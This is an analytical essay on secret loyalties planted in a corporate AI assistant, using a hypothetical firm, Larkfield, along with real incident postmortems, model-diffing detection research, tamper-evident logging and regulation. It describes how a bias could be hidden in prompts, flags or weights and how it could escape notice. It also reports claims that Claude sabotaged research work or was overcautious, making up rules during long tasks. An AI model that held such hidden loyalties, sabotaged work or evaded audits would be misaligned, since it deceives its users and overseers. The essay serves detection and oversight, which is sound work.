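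Banerjee's conditions are strictest for a loyalty that has to last and cover a whole company. Larkfield's chief executive might need that loyalty in only one product for the week of a board meeting, so he could rely on nobody opening the file for a few days. Readable text does not always get read, as the hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages became public only when an outside firm went looking. A plain-text clause therefore seems plausible as a short or local bias, but much less plausible as a permanent one.

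A change is harder to detect when it alters no document. Training on privileged instructions seems to give a model an internal sense of what its highest instructions are. Later training might shift that sense without changing the written prompt. Product engineers could then read all of Larkfield's system prompt and find no sign of the change. In the table, this belongs in the weights column, where fewer groups can see a change and nobody can read it as text.

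Whether anyone can change a model's internal sense of authority in this way is an open empirical question. Developers build models to adapt to different prompts, which may make that sense of authority easy to change. It may equally be tied to the rest of what the model learned in safety training, and then changing it would take a lot of data or visibly damage other behavior. The model would also have to follow the written prompt well enough to look normal while giving priority to something else, because a model that openly defied its prompt would be easy to catch.

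Auditors could run a fairly simple check by asking the model the same questions under the real system prompt and a neutral one, then comparing the answers. A model whose obedience had shifted might respond less to the prompt than it should. Other causes could also make it less responsive, so this result would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove that its obedience had shifted. The check requires access to both the prompt and the model, so under the access shown in the table, product engineers and auditors would have to cooperate.

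### Letting more people see

Banerjee recommends two common software practices: naming code owners who must approve any edit to the system prompt, and protecting the main copy so that unapproved edits cannot reach it. xAI said that someone got around its existing review process in May 2025, so the software has to enforce the rule for everybody, including administrators. An owner who reports to the person requesting the change is also a weak check. Larkfield could require a second approval from someone whom only the board can dismiss, at least for edits that mention the company, its management or its competitors.

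Approval works better when the approver knows what a line does. Since the April 2026 faults, Anthropic has said that it will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the coding tool's system prompt, and that it has built tools to make such changes easier to review and audit. Shorter prompts would also help, because a reviewer is more likely to notice an odd sentence in a short file. The Claude Code team told Willison that it had recently cut the tool's system prompt by 80 per cent, because detailed lists of prohibitions can make the newest models worse.

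Banerjee's second measure is to let alignment staff and red teams, who attack a company's own systems to find weaknesses, read the system prompt and its history of changes. This would help audits a great deal. In the tests by Lamerton and Roger, an auditor who knew neither the principal nor the situation found nothing. A clause that mentioned the chief executive would reveal the principal and perhaps the situation too. The history matters as much as the current text, because a tester who saw only today's prompt would miss a sentence that Larkfield had removed the day after the board meeting. Red teams would need the same access to filter rules, ranking settings and the list of adapters, which companies are less used to having reviewed.

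For weights, Banerjee proposes that no single team can make its model the company's main one. Independent teams would sign off on each promotion, and outside auditors would periodically check the process. He thinks a company is unlikely to adopt one team's model without broad agreement anyway, because changing the main model is expensive. He expects the security measures to need little new research but to slow staff down, so the obstacle is getting companies to adopt them.

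When a company publishes a system prompt, anyone can read it, including employees who would never get permission to open the file. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their main assistants, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their most advanced systems. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to include the system prompt in the report they give regulators on each model, but they do not have to show it to their users or staff.

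The prompts companies publish are also incomplete. Anthropic has released the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024, along with a log of changes, but these prompts do not apply to developers who call the model directly, and Willison found that they left out the model's tool descriptions. xAI's collection covers more, including text that it adds to requests from outside developers. But in July 2025 its published history lacked the sentence that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, which was about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Willison noted that xAI updated the collection by hand and suggested publishing new prompts there automatically when they go live.

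If the prompt were published automatically, no employee could forget a line or leave it out on request while copying it. Users could check the published copy against prompts extracted from the live service, though extracted prompts are imperfect. No company in the comparison publishes anything equivalent for its search rankings. A published prompt would also give Larkfield's director no information about an adapter that the service loaded only for her.

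## Would staff notice the change by using the product?

Employees who never open the prompt file might still notice the change, because staff at AI companies use their own products all day, which the industry calls dogfooding. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that each of its departments, from legal to recruiting, now relies on its coding tool Codex. Someone in Larkfield's marketing team might ask the assistant about the chief executive and find the answer oddly loyal.

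Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of changes that altered their products in ways they did not intend. The dates in these accounts show how long a company can take to work out what happened to its own product.

| What went wrong | Layer | Live | First complaints | When staff found the cause | Why internal checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | Product setting | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Soon after release | Known from the start | Tests showed only a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted |
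| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | Software that manages the conversation | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Mixed with those about the default | After more than a week of searching | It affected only resumed sessions, and two experiments hid it |
| Claude Code wrote too briefly | System prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Not dated separately | By 20 April | The tests were too narrow |
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers | Routing | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some platforms | Early August | After an investigation opened in late August | Tests did not measure the loss |
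| Claude inserted stray foreign characters | Serving software | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not dated separately | By 2 September | No release test looked for them |
| Claude sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Compiler for the chips | From 25 August 2025 to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Not dated separately | By 4 September for Haiku 3.5 | It came and went with unrelated conditions |
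| GPT-4o flattered its users | Weights | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Within three days | Provisional explanation by 2 May | No release test for flattery, and managers overrode testers' doubts |

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first its staff did not reproduce the problems by using the tool or running tests. It found three unrelated causes, all in the software around the model. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and staff had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual complaints.

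Anthropic had announced one of the three changes. Long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen, so the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and explained why in a message inside the product. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it. The company restored the old setting after 34 days of feedback.

The fault that deleted the model's reasoning was harder to find because it affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments added to the difficulty. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic called these old sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) had eleven of them open when he read the explanation and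 estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

Many employees were also using a different build from customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists this among the reasons that internal use did not expose the faults. Source code that Anthropic accidentally released in March suggests that the builds differed by more than a few new features. Ralabs' *What Anthropic accidentally taught us about building with AI* reports that the public prompt told the model to be extra concise, while employees got fuller instructions on writing clearly. oldeucryptoboi's *The Claude Code Leak* reports that a setting that marked employees' accounts gave them the same model with extra checks on its work. If these outsiders read the leaked code correctly, an Anthropic engineer could have used Claude Code all day without getting the answers that customers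 were complaining about.

Some of the best evidence of the decline came from Stella Laurenzo, director of AI at AMD, a customer. She analysed 6,852 of the company's session files, which recorded nearly 235,000 actions by the tool. TechRadar reported her finding that cases of the model giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. In an early reply, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, told her that one of the changes she had noticed hid the model's reasoning but did not reduce it. Anthropic later confirmed faults that matched many of the symptoms she described, and Fortune (2026) reported that users had felt "gaslit" by the company's first responses.

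Laurenzo could count abandoned tasks, but a customer who wanted to show that Larkfield's assistant had become more favorable to the company's chief executive would have to judge the slant of each answer, and would probably have far fewer examples.

### A routing fault that began with one request in 125

Misrouted requests led to the 2025 complaints about Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that, from 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests among its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

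About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. Two more faults, introduced in the last week of August, caused other symptoms, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English reply.

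Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers could not freely read the bad conversations because the company's privacy rules restrict their access, especially to those that users haven't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect them with that day's server change.

The same privacy rules would protect Larkfield's director but also make a biased answer to her harder to find. Staff would probably see it only if she reported it, and she would have no reason to report advice that seemed sound.

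### An update that testers found slightly off

GPT-4o's sycophancy came from a change to the weights, and OpenAI noticed it much sooner. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI thinks the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model praised users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

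Before the launch, the model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none named flattery as the problem. OpenAI launched the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and users' feedback that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. An OpenAI employee publicly blamed the old system prompt, but the company later said that the suspected phrase in it was not the cause and that the new prompt had been a temporary workaround (Willison, 2025).

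This detection was fast because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the flattery appeared in conversations on almost any subject. A preference for one company's chief executive would appear in very few conversations. The pre-launch trial is a closer parallel to Larkfield because the users who encountered the bias in that trial liked it. Similarly, a director who already wanted to keep the chief executive might give the assistant's advice a thumbs-up.

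Another of OpenAI's trained-in habits was narrower and took the company months to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in a check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent. Staff did not find that alarming, and they traced the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

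The cause was a reward intended for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it overused the word too. OpenAI's employees noticed this immediately when they tested the model in Codex, and the company added the instruction against goblins. The employees already knew what to look for, and mentions of goblins are easy to spot in discussions of software.

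### The odds that an employee sees a biased answer

Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 employees who each send the assistant 20 queries a day. Suppose also that one query in 10,000 touches on the chief executive, and that half of those queries get a biased answer. These figures are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic works. If f is the share of queries about him and b is the share of those that get a biased answer, the chance that at least one of n queries gets one is:

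P = 1 − (1 − f × b)ⁿ

Here f × b is 1/20,000. Staff send 20,000 queries a day, so the probability that at least one employee is shown a biased answer in a day is P = 1 − (19,999/20,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Over a five-day week it is above 99 per cent.

That employee would also have to recognise it. In the e-book experiments described earlier, participants detected the chatbot's steering less than 10 per cent of the time. Let r be the share of biased answers that readers recognise, and s the share of staff queries that pass through the same configuration as the director's:

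P = 1 − (1 − f × b × r × s)ⁿ

| Assumptions | One day | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased answer appears to an employee (r = 1, s = 1) | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| An employee recognises one (r = 0.1, s = 1) | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| The same, with a tenth of staff queries on the director's configuration (r = 0.1, s = 0.1) | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| The same, with no staff queries on it (s = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

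If the bias ran only during the week of the board meeting, probably no one at Larkfield would recognise it, even if every employee used the same version as the director. If a feature flag applied it only to directors' accounts, staff could not encounter it in their own use, however many queries they sent.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Employees may ask about their own boss far more often than once in 10,000 queries, especially when his job is in doubt, and they know enough about him to spot a strange omission. But a growing share of staff queries comes from automated tasks in which nobody reads each answer. One developer quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious when he is using the tool himself, but goes unnoticed in an automated sequence until several steps later. The formula also treats queries as independent, although one employee may ask the same question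 ten times.

Staff who recognise a bad answer still can't conclude from it that the product has changed. Anthropic's routing fault affected about 160 times the share of requests assumed for Larkfield's bias, and it did so for more than three weeks without the company identifying it. An employee who gets one odd answer about the chief executive will probably blame chance.

Deliberate testing finds a bias much faster than waiting for it to turn up. If half of all answers about the chief executive are biased, five questions about him give a 97 per cent chance of at least one biased answer (1 − 0.5⁵). The tester could recognise the bias by asking the same questions with another executive's name, as the director could. But the tester would need an account that gets the director's configuration, and a reason to suspect the chief executive.

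### Accidents and deliberate bias

All of these cases were accidents or misjudgments, and most made the product visibly worse. Programmers complain when a tool loses the context of a task, but a director who receives a well-written, biased recommendation has no obvious reason to complain. Whoever ordered the bias would also want to avoid complaints. The delays in these cases therefore probably understate how long a narrow, deliberate bias could run before anyone noticed it in use.

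In some cases, staff might discover the change. The politically loaded lines in Grok's prompt drew attention quickly because they concerned famous people and contested subjects. The people who make a deliberate change also know about it already. And once somebody suspected a bias, a sentence in the system prompt would take much less time to find than an intermittent compiler fault. These points help most when the bias is crude or the people who built it are willing to talk.

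Users' suspicion is also weak evidence, because people report deliberate sabotage when the cause may be something else. In November 2026, according to El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, the startup founder Pietro Schirano said Claude models tried to sabotage AI research at every stage. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied that the company had trained Claude to do this. He attributed much of the behaviour to excessive caution, saying the model sticks too rigidly to rules it makes up during long tasks. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had limited the AI research abilities of Fable 5.2, but said this did not silently spoil anyone's work.

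Some accusations relied on Claude's own statements about what it had done. Drew Breunig, another startup founder, replied that asking a model proves nothing, because a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise. If Larkfield's director accused the assistant of favouring the chief executive, it might apologise whether or not it was biased.

### What the companies changed

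After the 2026 faults, Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code. OpenAI had gone further in October 2025, after receiving complaints about Codex but finding no immediate evidence of the problems in its own usage. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), it moved all employees to the same setup as outside users until the investigation was over. It also removed more than 60 feature flags and began removing another 80, because each flag was another way for users to get different products.

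At Larkfield, both measures would raise s, but they would not guarantee that anyone noticed the bias. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch writes that a fault in how Codex ran other programs shipped on 1 October 2025 and that OpenAI's investigation missed it. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. This is his own account, but if it is accurate, OpenAI's staff could have run into the fault in their own work for weeks without identifying it.

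The companies also changed their tests. In 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. That did not prevent the 2026 faults, which were in the coding tool's own software and did not affect the service that developers call directly. Anthropic then added longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable. A sentence about Larkfield's chief executive would not make its model less capable, so it would not have to go through those steps.

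OpenAI's response to the flattery is more relevant to this kind of bias. It said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, to consider letting volunteers try models early, and to announce even subtle updates. Under similar rules, a tester at Larkfield who sensed something slightly wrong with the assistant's loyalty could delay a release, if the manager who received her objection was free to act on it. But those checks apply when the company launches a model, and a prompt edit in the week of the board meeting might not count as a launch.

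Both companies also made it easier to act on users' reports. OpenAI rebuilt the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, and staff were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. A similar command would let Larkfield's engineers see which prompt, filters and model had produced the director's answer, if she reported it and the company still had the records.

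## What records does each route leave, and how long do they last?

The director at Larkfield might not question the assistant's advice until weeks after the board meeting, and by then the company could have deleted the records that would explain it. Companies keep records to trace faults, catch abuse and return to earlier versions, and delete them to protect users' privacy or save storage. They rarely consider bias toward a leader in these decisions, so the evidence that survives depends largely on which part of the service the leader had someone change.

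### What each part of the service records

Engineers usually store a system prompt in version control, software that saves every edit with its date, the account that made it and the wording it replaced. The service also logs requests. A log entry is most useful if it includes everything the model received, or at least the prompt's version number. If it holds only the director's question and the answer, an investigator has to work out which prompt was in use.

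For routers, filters and feature flags, a configuration history shows what the rules were on a given day, and a decision log shows what happened to one request, such as which model answered and which flags applied to the account. With only the configuration history, Larkfield could show that a rule existed when the director asked her question, but not that it had affected her. Some routers and filters are trained models with no written rules, so the company would need saved copies of them.

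Retrieval is harder to reconstruct because a search system keeps updating its index, the store of documents it searches, as pages appear and vanish. If the request log included the articles the model read, an investigator could read them too, but she would need the index and ranking settings from the day of the request to find out which articles the search had passed over.

Training leaves the largest files. It leaves checkpoints and training data, along with run settings that list the starting checkpoint, the data sets and the number of training steps. Compute records show how many chips a job used, when, and under which account.

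| Record | Who controls it | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt version history | Product engineers and administrators | Up to the company | Yes | What the prompt said, when it changed and under whose account |
| Logged requests and answers | Safeguards and platform staff | 30 days for Fable 5 requests and for OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs; no retention for some OpenAI customers | Yes, if privacy rules allow | What one user asked and received |
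| Router, filter and flag settings | Serving and safeguards staff | Up to the company | Yes, unless the rule is a trained model | Which rules applied, and to which accounts |
| Decision logs | Serving and safeguards staff | Up to the company | Yes, with a key to the codes | Which model and filters handled one request |
| Search index and ranking settings | Search staff | Up to the company | Documents yes, ranking only partly | What the model could have read |
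| Checkpoints | Training and security staff | At Anthropic, the company's lifetime for released models | No, only by testing or measurement | How the model behaves |
| Training data | Training researchers | Up to the company | Yes, but there is too much to read in full | What the model learned from |
| Run settings and compute records | Training staff; a cloud host may have its own copy | Up to the company | Yes | When a training run took place and which account started it |

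When the company decides how long to keep a record, it may last many years or a few days. Version histories tend to last because engineers rely on them and text takes up little space. Old search indexes are large and have little everyday use, so a company has less reason to keep them.

### An edit that lasted five days

Suppose someone at Larkfield adds a sentence favouring the chief executive to the system prompt on 2 March and removes it on 6 March. The director asks her question on 4 March. Larkfield deletes request logs after 30 days, so the log of her conversation disappears on 3 April, before she becomes suspicious on 15 April.

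An investigator who tests the assistant on 15 April will find nothing wrong, but the version history still contains the sentence, with the dates of both edits and the account that made each one. A reader needs no technical skill to understand the sentence. Without the request log, though, nobody can be sure that the director's question went to that version of the prompt. She may have used a mobile app with its own prompt, or a flag may have put her account in a test group with a different prompt.

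If someone had changed the live setting without going through version control, the request logs might be the only record of the sentence. The last of those logs would disappear on 5 April, ten days before the director complained.

The timing of an investigation matters much less when the bias is in the weights. The investigator could put the director's question to the same checkpoint hundreds of times on 15 April, or a year later if Larkfield still had a copy, and observe the behaviour directly instead of relying on a description of it. But the weights don't record when the training happened, whose account was used or why it was done. A trained model might therefore contain nothing that identifies the employee responsible, even if he could have been identified from a one-line prompt edit.

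### What preserved weights can prove

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models put to significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gave reasons unrelated to investigations, including users' attachment to particular models, research on older models and the possibility that models have interests. When it retires a model, Anthropic will also interview it and keep the transcript along with the company's analysis. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

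Under a similar promise, Larkfield would keep the weights of a biased model long after customers had stopped using it. The promise would not cover the prompts, filters and adapters that surrounded the model, its training data, or checkpoints that the company saved during training and never used. It also would not give anyone outside the company the right to examine the weights.

The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a secret loyalty is more likely to leave incriminating traces if someone inserted it deliberately than if it arose by accident, because a person has to intervene in the training process. These traces may appear in logs, data, commit history (the record of edits to code) or comparisons of weights. The essay cites an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training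 data that had produced it.

The model's behaviour is much weaker evidence against a person. The essay argues that a loyalty to the chief executive could arise by accident, because it is a simple goal for a model that knows which company made it, and because loyalty to one's creators is common in the stories models learn from. The more prominent a person is in the training data, the less a loyalty to him incriminates anyone. Larkfield's chief executive would probably be prominent in Larkfield's data, so he could claim the loyalty was accidental. A loyalty that seemed designed to escape detection would be more incriminating. An employee might still claim to have built a test model whose transcripts leaked into the real training data, though the essay argues that this story would probably not survive scrutiny.

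An investigator trying to find out who was responsible would learn more from the records of the training run than from the weights. A folder of several thousand memos defending the chief executive, with a creation date and an owner, would be hard to explain as an accident. If Larkfield had deleted that folder and kept the model, the investigator could show that the model was biased and still not know who was responsible.

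### Marks left by fine-tuning

The weights can sometimes reveal what the deleted data was about. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. They gave both versions the opening words of 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the subject, then averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

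δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Researchers interpreted δ by identifying the words it would push a model to produce. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "culinary". When they added δ to the trained model's activations as it wrote, as with a steering vector, its answers began to resemble the training data.

The team gave these readings to an AI agent and let it ask both versions of the model five questions. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 test models, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights. An agent without the readings did so for only 39 per cent, even when it could ask 50 questions. The readings were still useful when the team compared the trained model with a much earlier version, from before its general training as a chat assistant. That would help at Larkfield if nobody had saved the checkpoint from just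 before the biased training.

Minder and colleagues think the marks are a form of overfitting, in which a model learns its examples too closely. Every example shared a theme, so the model could do better in training by representing that theme whatever it was reading. When the team removed δ from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their training texts, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text.

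That explanation suggests the marks should fade as the training data becomes more varied. General chat-assistant training, which covers many subjects, left few or no marks. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data mostly removed them, though some models then learned the false facts less well. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into a model survived when ordinary conversations made up most of the training data, so a model could plausibly keep a loyalty after most of the readable marks had gone. Minder and colleagues warn that their test models are unrealistically easy to read.

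Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a signal that dilution weakens less. Before a model chooses each word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The team ran the original and trained models on 1,000 ordinary texts and calculated how far training had raised the score of each word v:

Δ(v) = logit_after(v) − logit_before(v)

Researchers listed the 100 words that had risen most at each of the first 30 positions in a text, then counted how often each word appeared on these lists. A word that kept appearing on the lists for unrelated texts was a clue to the training. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part narrow data.

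The team also tried the method on a copy of the model from the auditing exercise, Llama 3.3 70B, which had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer and had then been trained to hide them. The word list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, corresponded to a belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them. But the team already had the list of beliefs to match the words against. Without that list, an auditor who saw "chocolate" would have a clue but would still need to work out what the model did with it. The results also depended on the choice of texts. Words for colours, which pointed to a belief about Spanish answers, appeared only when the team used Spanish or multilingual texts.

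The chief executive's name could appear on such a list for Larkfield's model, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show why an investigator should interpret it cautiously. They built small models with hidden behaviours, one of which took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they reflected what the training had covered. If Larkfield had trained its assistant on the chief executive's biography for harmless reasons, his name could rise in the list without any bias.

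Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared weights directly. Their best method placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. Each type of method failed against at least one deliberate countermeasure, so an investigator should use more than one type. All of this work used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no evidence on substantially larger models either.

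### How hashes, signatures and append-only logs expose tampering

Records are useful only if nobody has altered them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed fingerprinting weights with a hash, and companies can use hashes to detect changes to any file, including prompts and settings.

A hash function turns a file of any size, from one sentence to a checkpoint of several terabytes, into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If Larkfield computed the code for its system prompt on 1 March and again on 4 March, different codes would prove that the text had changed, though not how.

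The comparison works only if the stored code is genuine. An engineer who could replace both the prompt and the stored code would leave no mismatch. To guard against this, the approver can sign the code with a secret key, creating a digital signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. Without the secret key, the engineer could not produce a valid signature for the altered prompt, so software that loads only signed files would refuse it.

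A signature shows that someone approved a file but not what came before or after it. An append-only log, to which people can add entries but not change old ones, preserves the sequence. Each entry r includes the code of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the code for entry number i. Suppose Larkfield's edit of 2 March is entry 40, and the log has 300 entries by 15 April. If an administrator rewrites entry 40, its code changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 41. To hide the change, he would have to recalculate the codes for entries 41 to 300 as well. Git, the most widely used version-control software, links its records of edits in a similar way.

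A computer can recalculate 260 codes in a fraction of a second, so the chain alone does not stop an administrator who controls the whole log from rewriting it. Someone outside his control has to hold an earlier code. If Larkfield sent its latest code to an outside audit firm every evening, the firm would have the code from 2 March, and the rewritten log would not match it. The firm would learn nothing confidential, because the code does not reveal the log's contents. Some public logs serve the same purpose. Sigstore, an open-source project, runs one for software signatures, and developers can also use it for model files.

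To protect privacy and still allow investigation, Larkfield could delete the text of the director's conversation after 30 days but keep the codes for the conversation, the prompt, the checkpoint, any adapter and the settings. If she later produced an exact saved copy, a matching code would show that it was genuine. The other codes would show which configuration had answered her, if Larkfield still had the files they referred to.

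These measures are much weaker when the person who approves changes is the suspect. A prompt that the chief executive orders and an authorised engineer signs has a valid signature. A fingerprint will still match if the checkpoint was already biased when the company computed the fingerprint. The chief executive has no user account, so the log would list the change under the engineer's, and the engineer might describe it as "tone improvements". If the serving software can load an adapter without recording it, the log will omit the adapter even if its chain of entries is intact.

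*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* recommends cryptographic protection for a model's constitution and other privileged documents, along with approval by several people. These measures would stop an engineer who acted alone. They would stop the chief executive only if an approver who answered to the board held one of the required keys, and if an outsider checked that the serving software refused unsigned files.

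### Records outside the company's control

The director's own copy may outlast all of Larkfield's records. Users can save conversations as screenshots or exported files, and business customers often log every call their software makes. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code relied on such files. A saved conversation shows what one account received on one date. But anyone can fake a screenshot, and the user's copy normally leaves out the system prompt, the routing decision and the articles the search rejected.

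Pooling many users' copies would not necessarily reveal a narrow bias. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods of finding differences between models from their outputs alone, and neither detected that one model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Such methods cannot find a difference that does not appear in the outputs they examine.

Volunteers' collections of extracted prompts, and the prompts that companies publish, are better for dating a change. A company can't easily withdraw a dated copy from a site it doesn't run, as Meta found with WhatsApp's help pages. Larkfield's sentence was live for only five days, so someone would have had to extract the prompt in that time, from an account that received it.

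Cloud hosts also keep records. By default, Amazon Web Services lets customers look up the past 90 days of administrative actions on their accounts. Google Cloud keeps a comparable log for 400 days, which customers cannot shorten. If Larkfield rented its chips, such logs and the bills could show that somebody started a training job on a certain night, but not what the job taught the model. A small run to train an adapter might also look like any of the hundreds of experiments an AI company runs. A company that owns its data centres has no such outside record.

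A court can order a company to stop deleting records, but the order protects only records that still exist. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The order came in a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers had brought, and OpenAI's duty to keep new data under it ended that September. If a Larkfield shareholder sued on 15 April, the court could order the company to keep the version history and the checkpoint, but the director's log entry would have been deleted 12 days earlier.

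### What the law requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, and its *Code of Practice* (2025) explains one way to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, the code's transparency chapter commits companies to draw up model documentation and keep it up to date. The safety chapter goes further, but the European Commission says it applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

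The report that a company gives the EU's AI Office under the safety chapter describes the system prompt, the model's training method and data, and the differences between versions. The company also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office would therefore hold dated evidence that Larkfield's chief executive could not edit.

The code does not specify which system prompt to include when a company uses several. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it must mean the prompts for all the company's own products that use the model. He points out that Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view of certain political questions, while its prompt for outside developers did not. He also suggests comparing the submitted prompts with those that third parties have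 extracted, since a large mismatch could mean the company no longer uses the version it submitted. On his reading, the code does not generally cover prompts that other firms write when they build on the model.

Even on Chan's broad reading, the code would probably not capture a prompt edit that lasted five days. A company must update its report when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model's behaviour or its use in products has changed materially. Adding a sentence about one executive is unlikely to meet that test. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. A sentence added on 2 March and removed on 6 March could be missing from the reports before and after it. Each update has a changelog with a date and a reason, but it lists changes to the report, not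 every change to the prompt.

Further training is more likely to require an update, because the code lists it as one way a model may change materially. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the company must finish the update before releasing the changed model. But the company decides whether a change is material to the large-scale risks the code covers, such as loss of control over AI systems. A slight preference for Larkfield's management might not count as material.

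The AI Office can also ask for more. The code's tenth commitment includes a detailed description of how the company builds the model into its products, and Chan thinks system prompts probably belong in it. Signatories keep that documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. Once it applies, the AI Act's logging rule will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A general assistant that gives a director advice would probably not be a high-risk system.

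California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. If they redact these documents, they must keep the full text for five years. The law does not require a history of system prompts. It defines catastrophic risk by events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and its whistleblower rules mainly protect safety staff who report dangers of that scale. A Larkfield engineer who reported a biased prompt would probably have to rely on other laws.

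*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), explicitly mentions prompts. It sets out how federal agencies should buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Praise for a chief executive may be neither partisan nor ideological, but misleading praise could breach the truthfulness rule.

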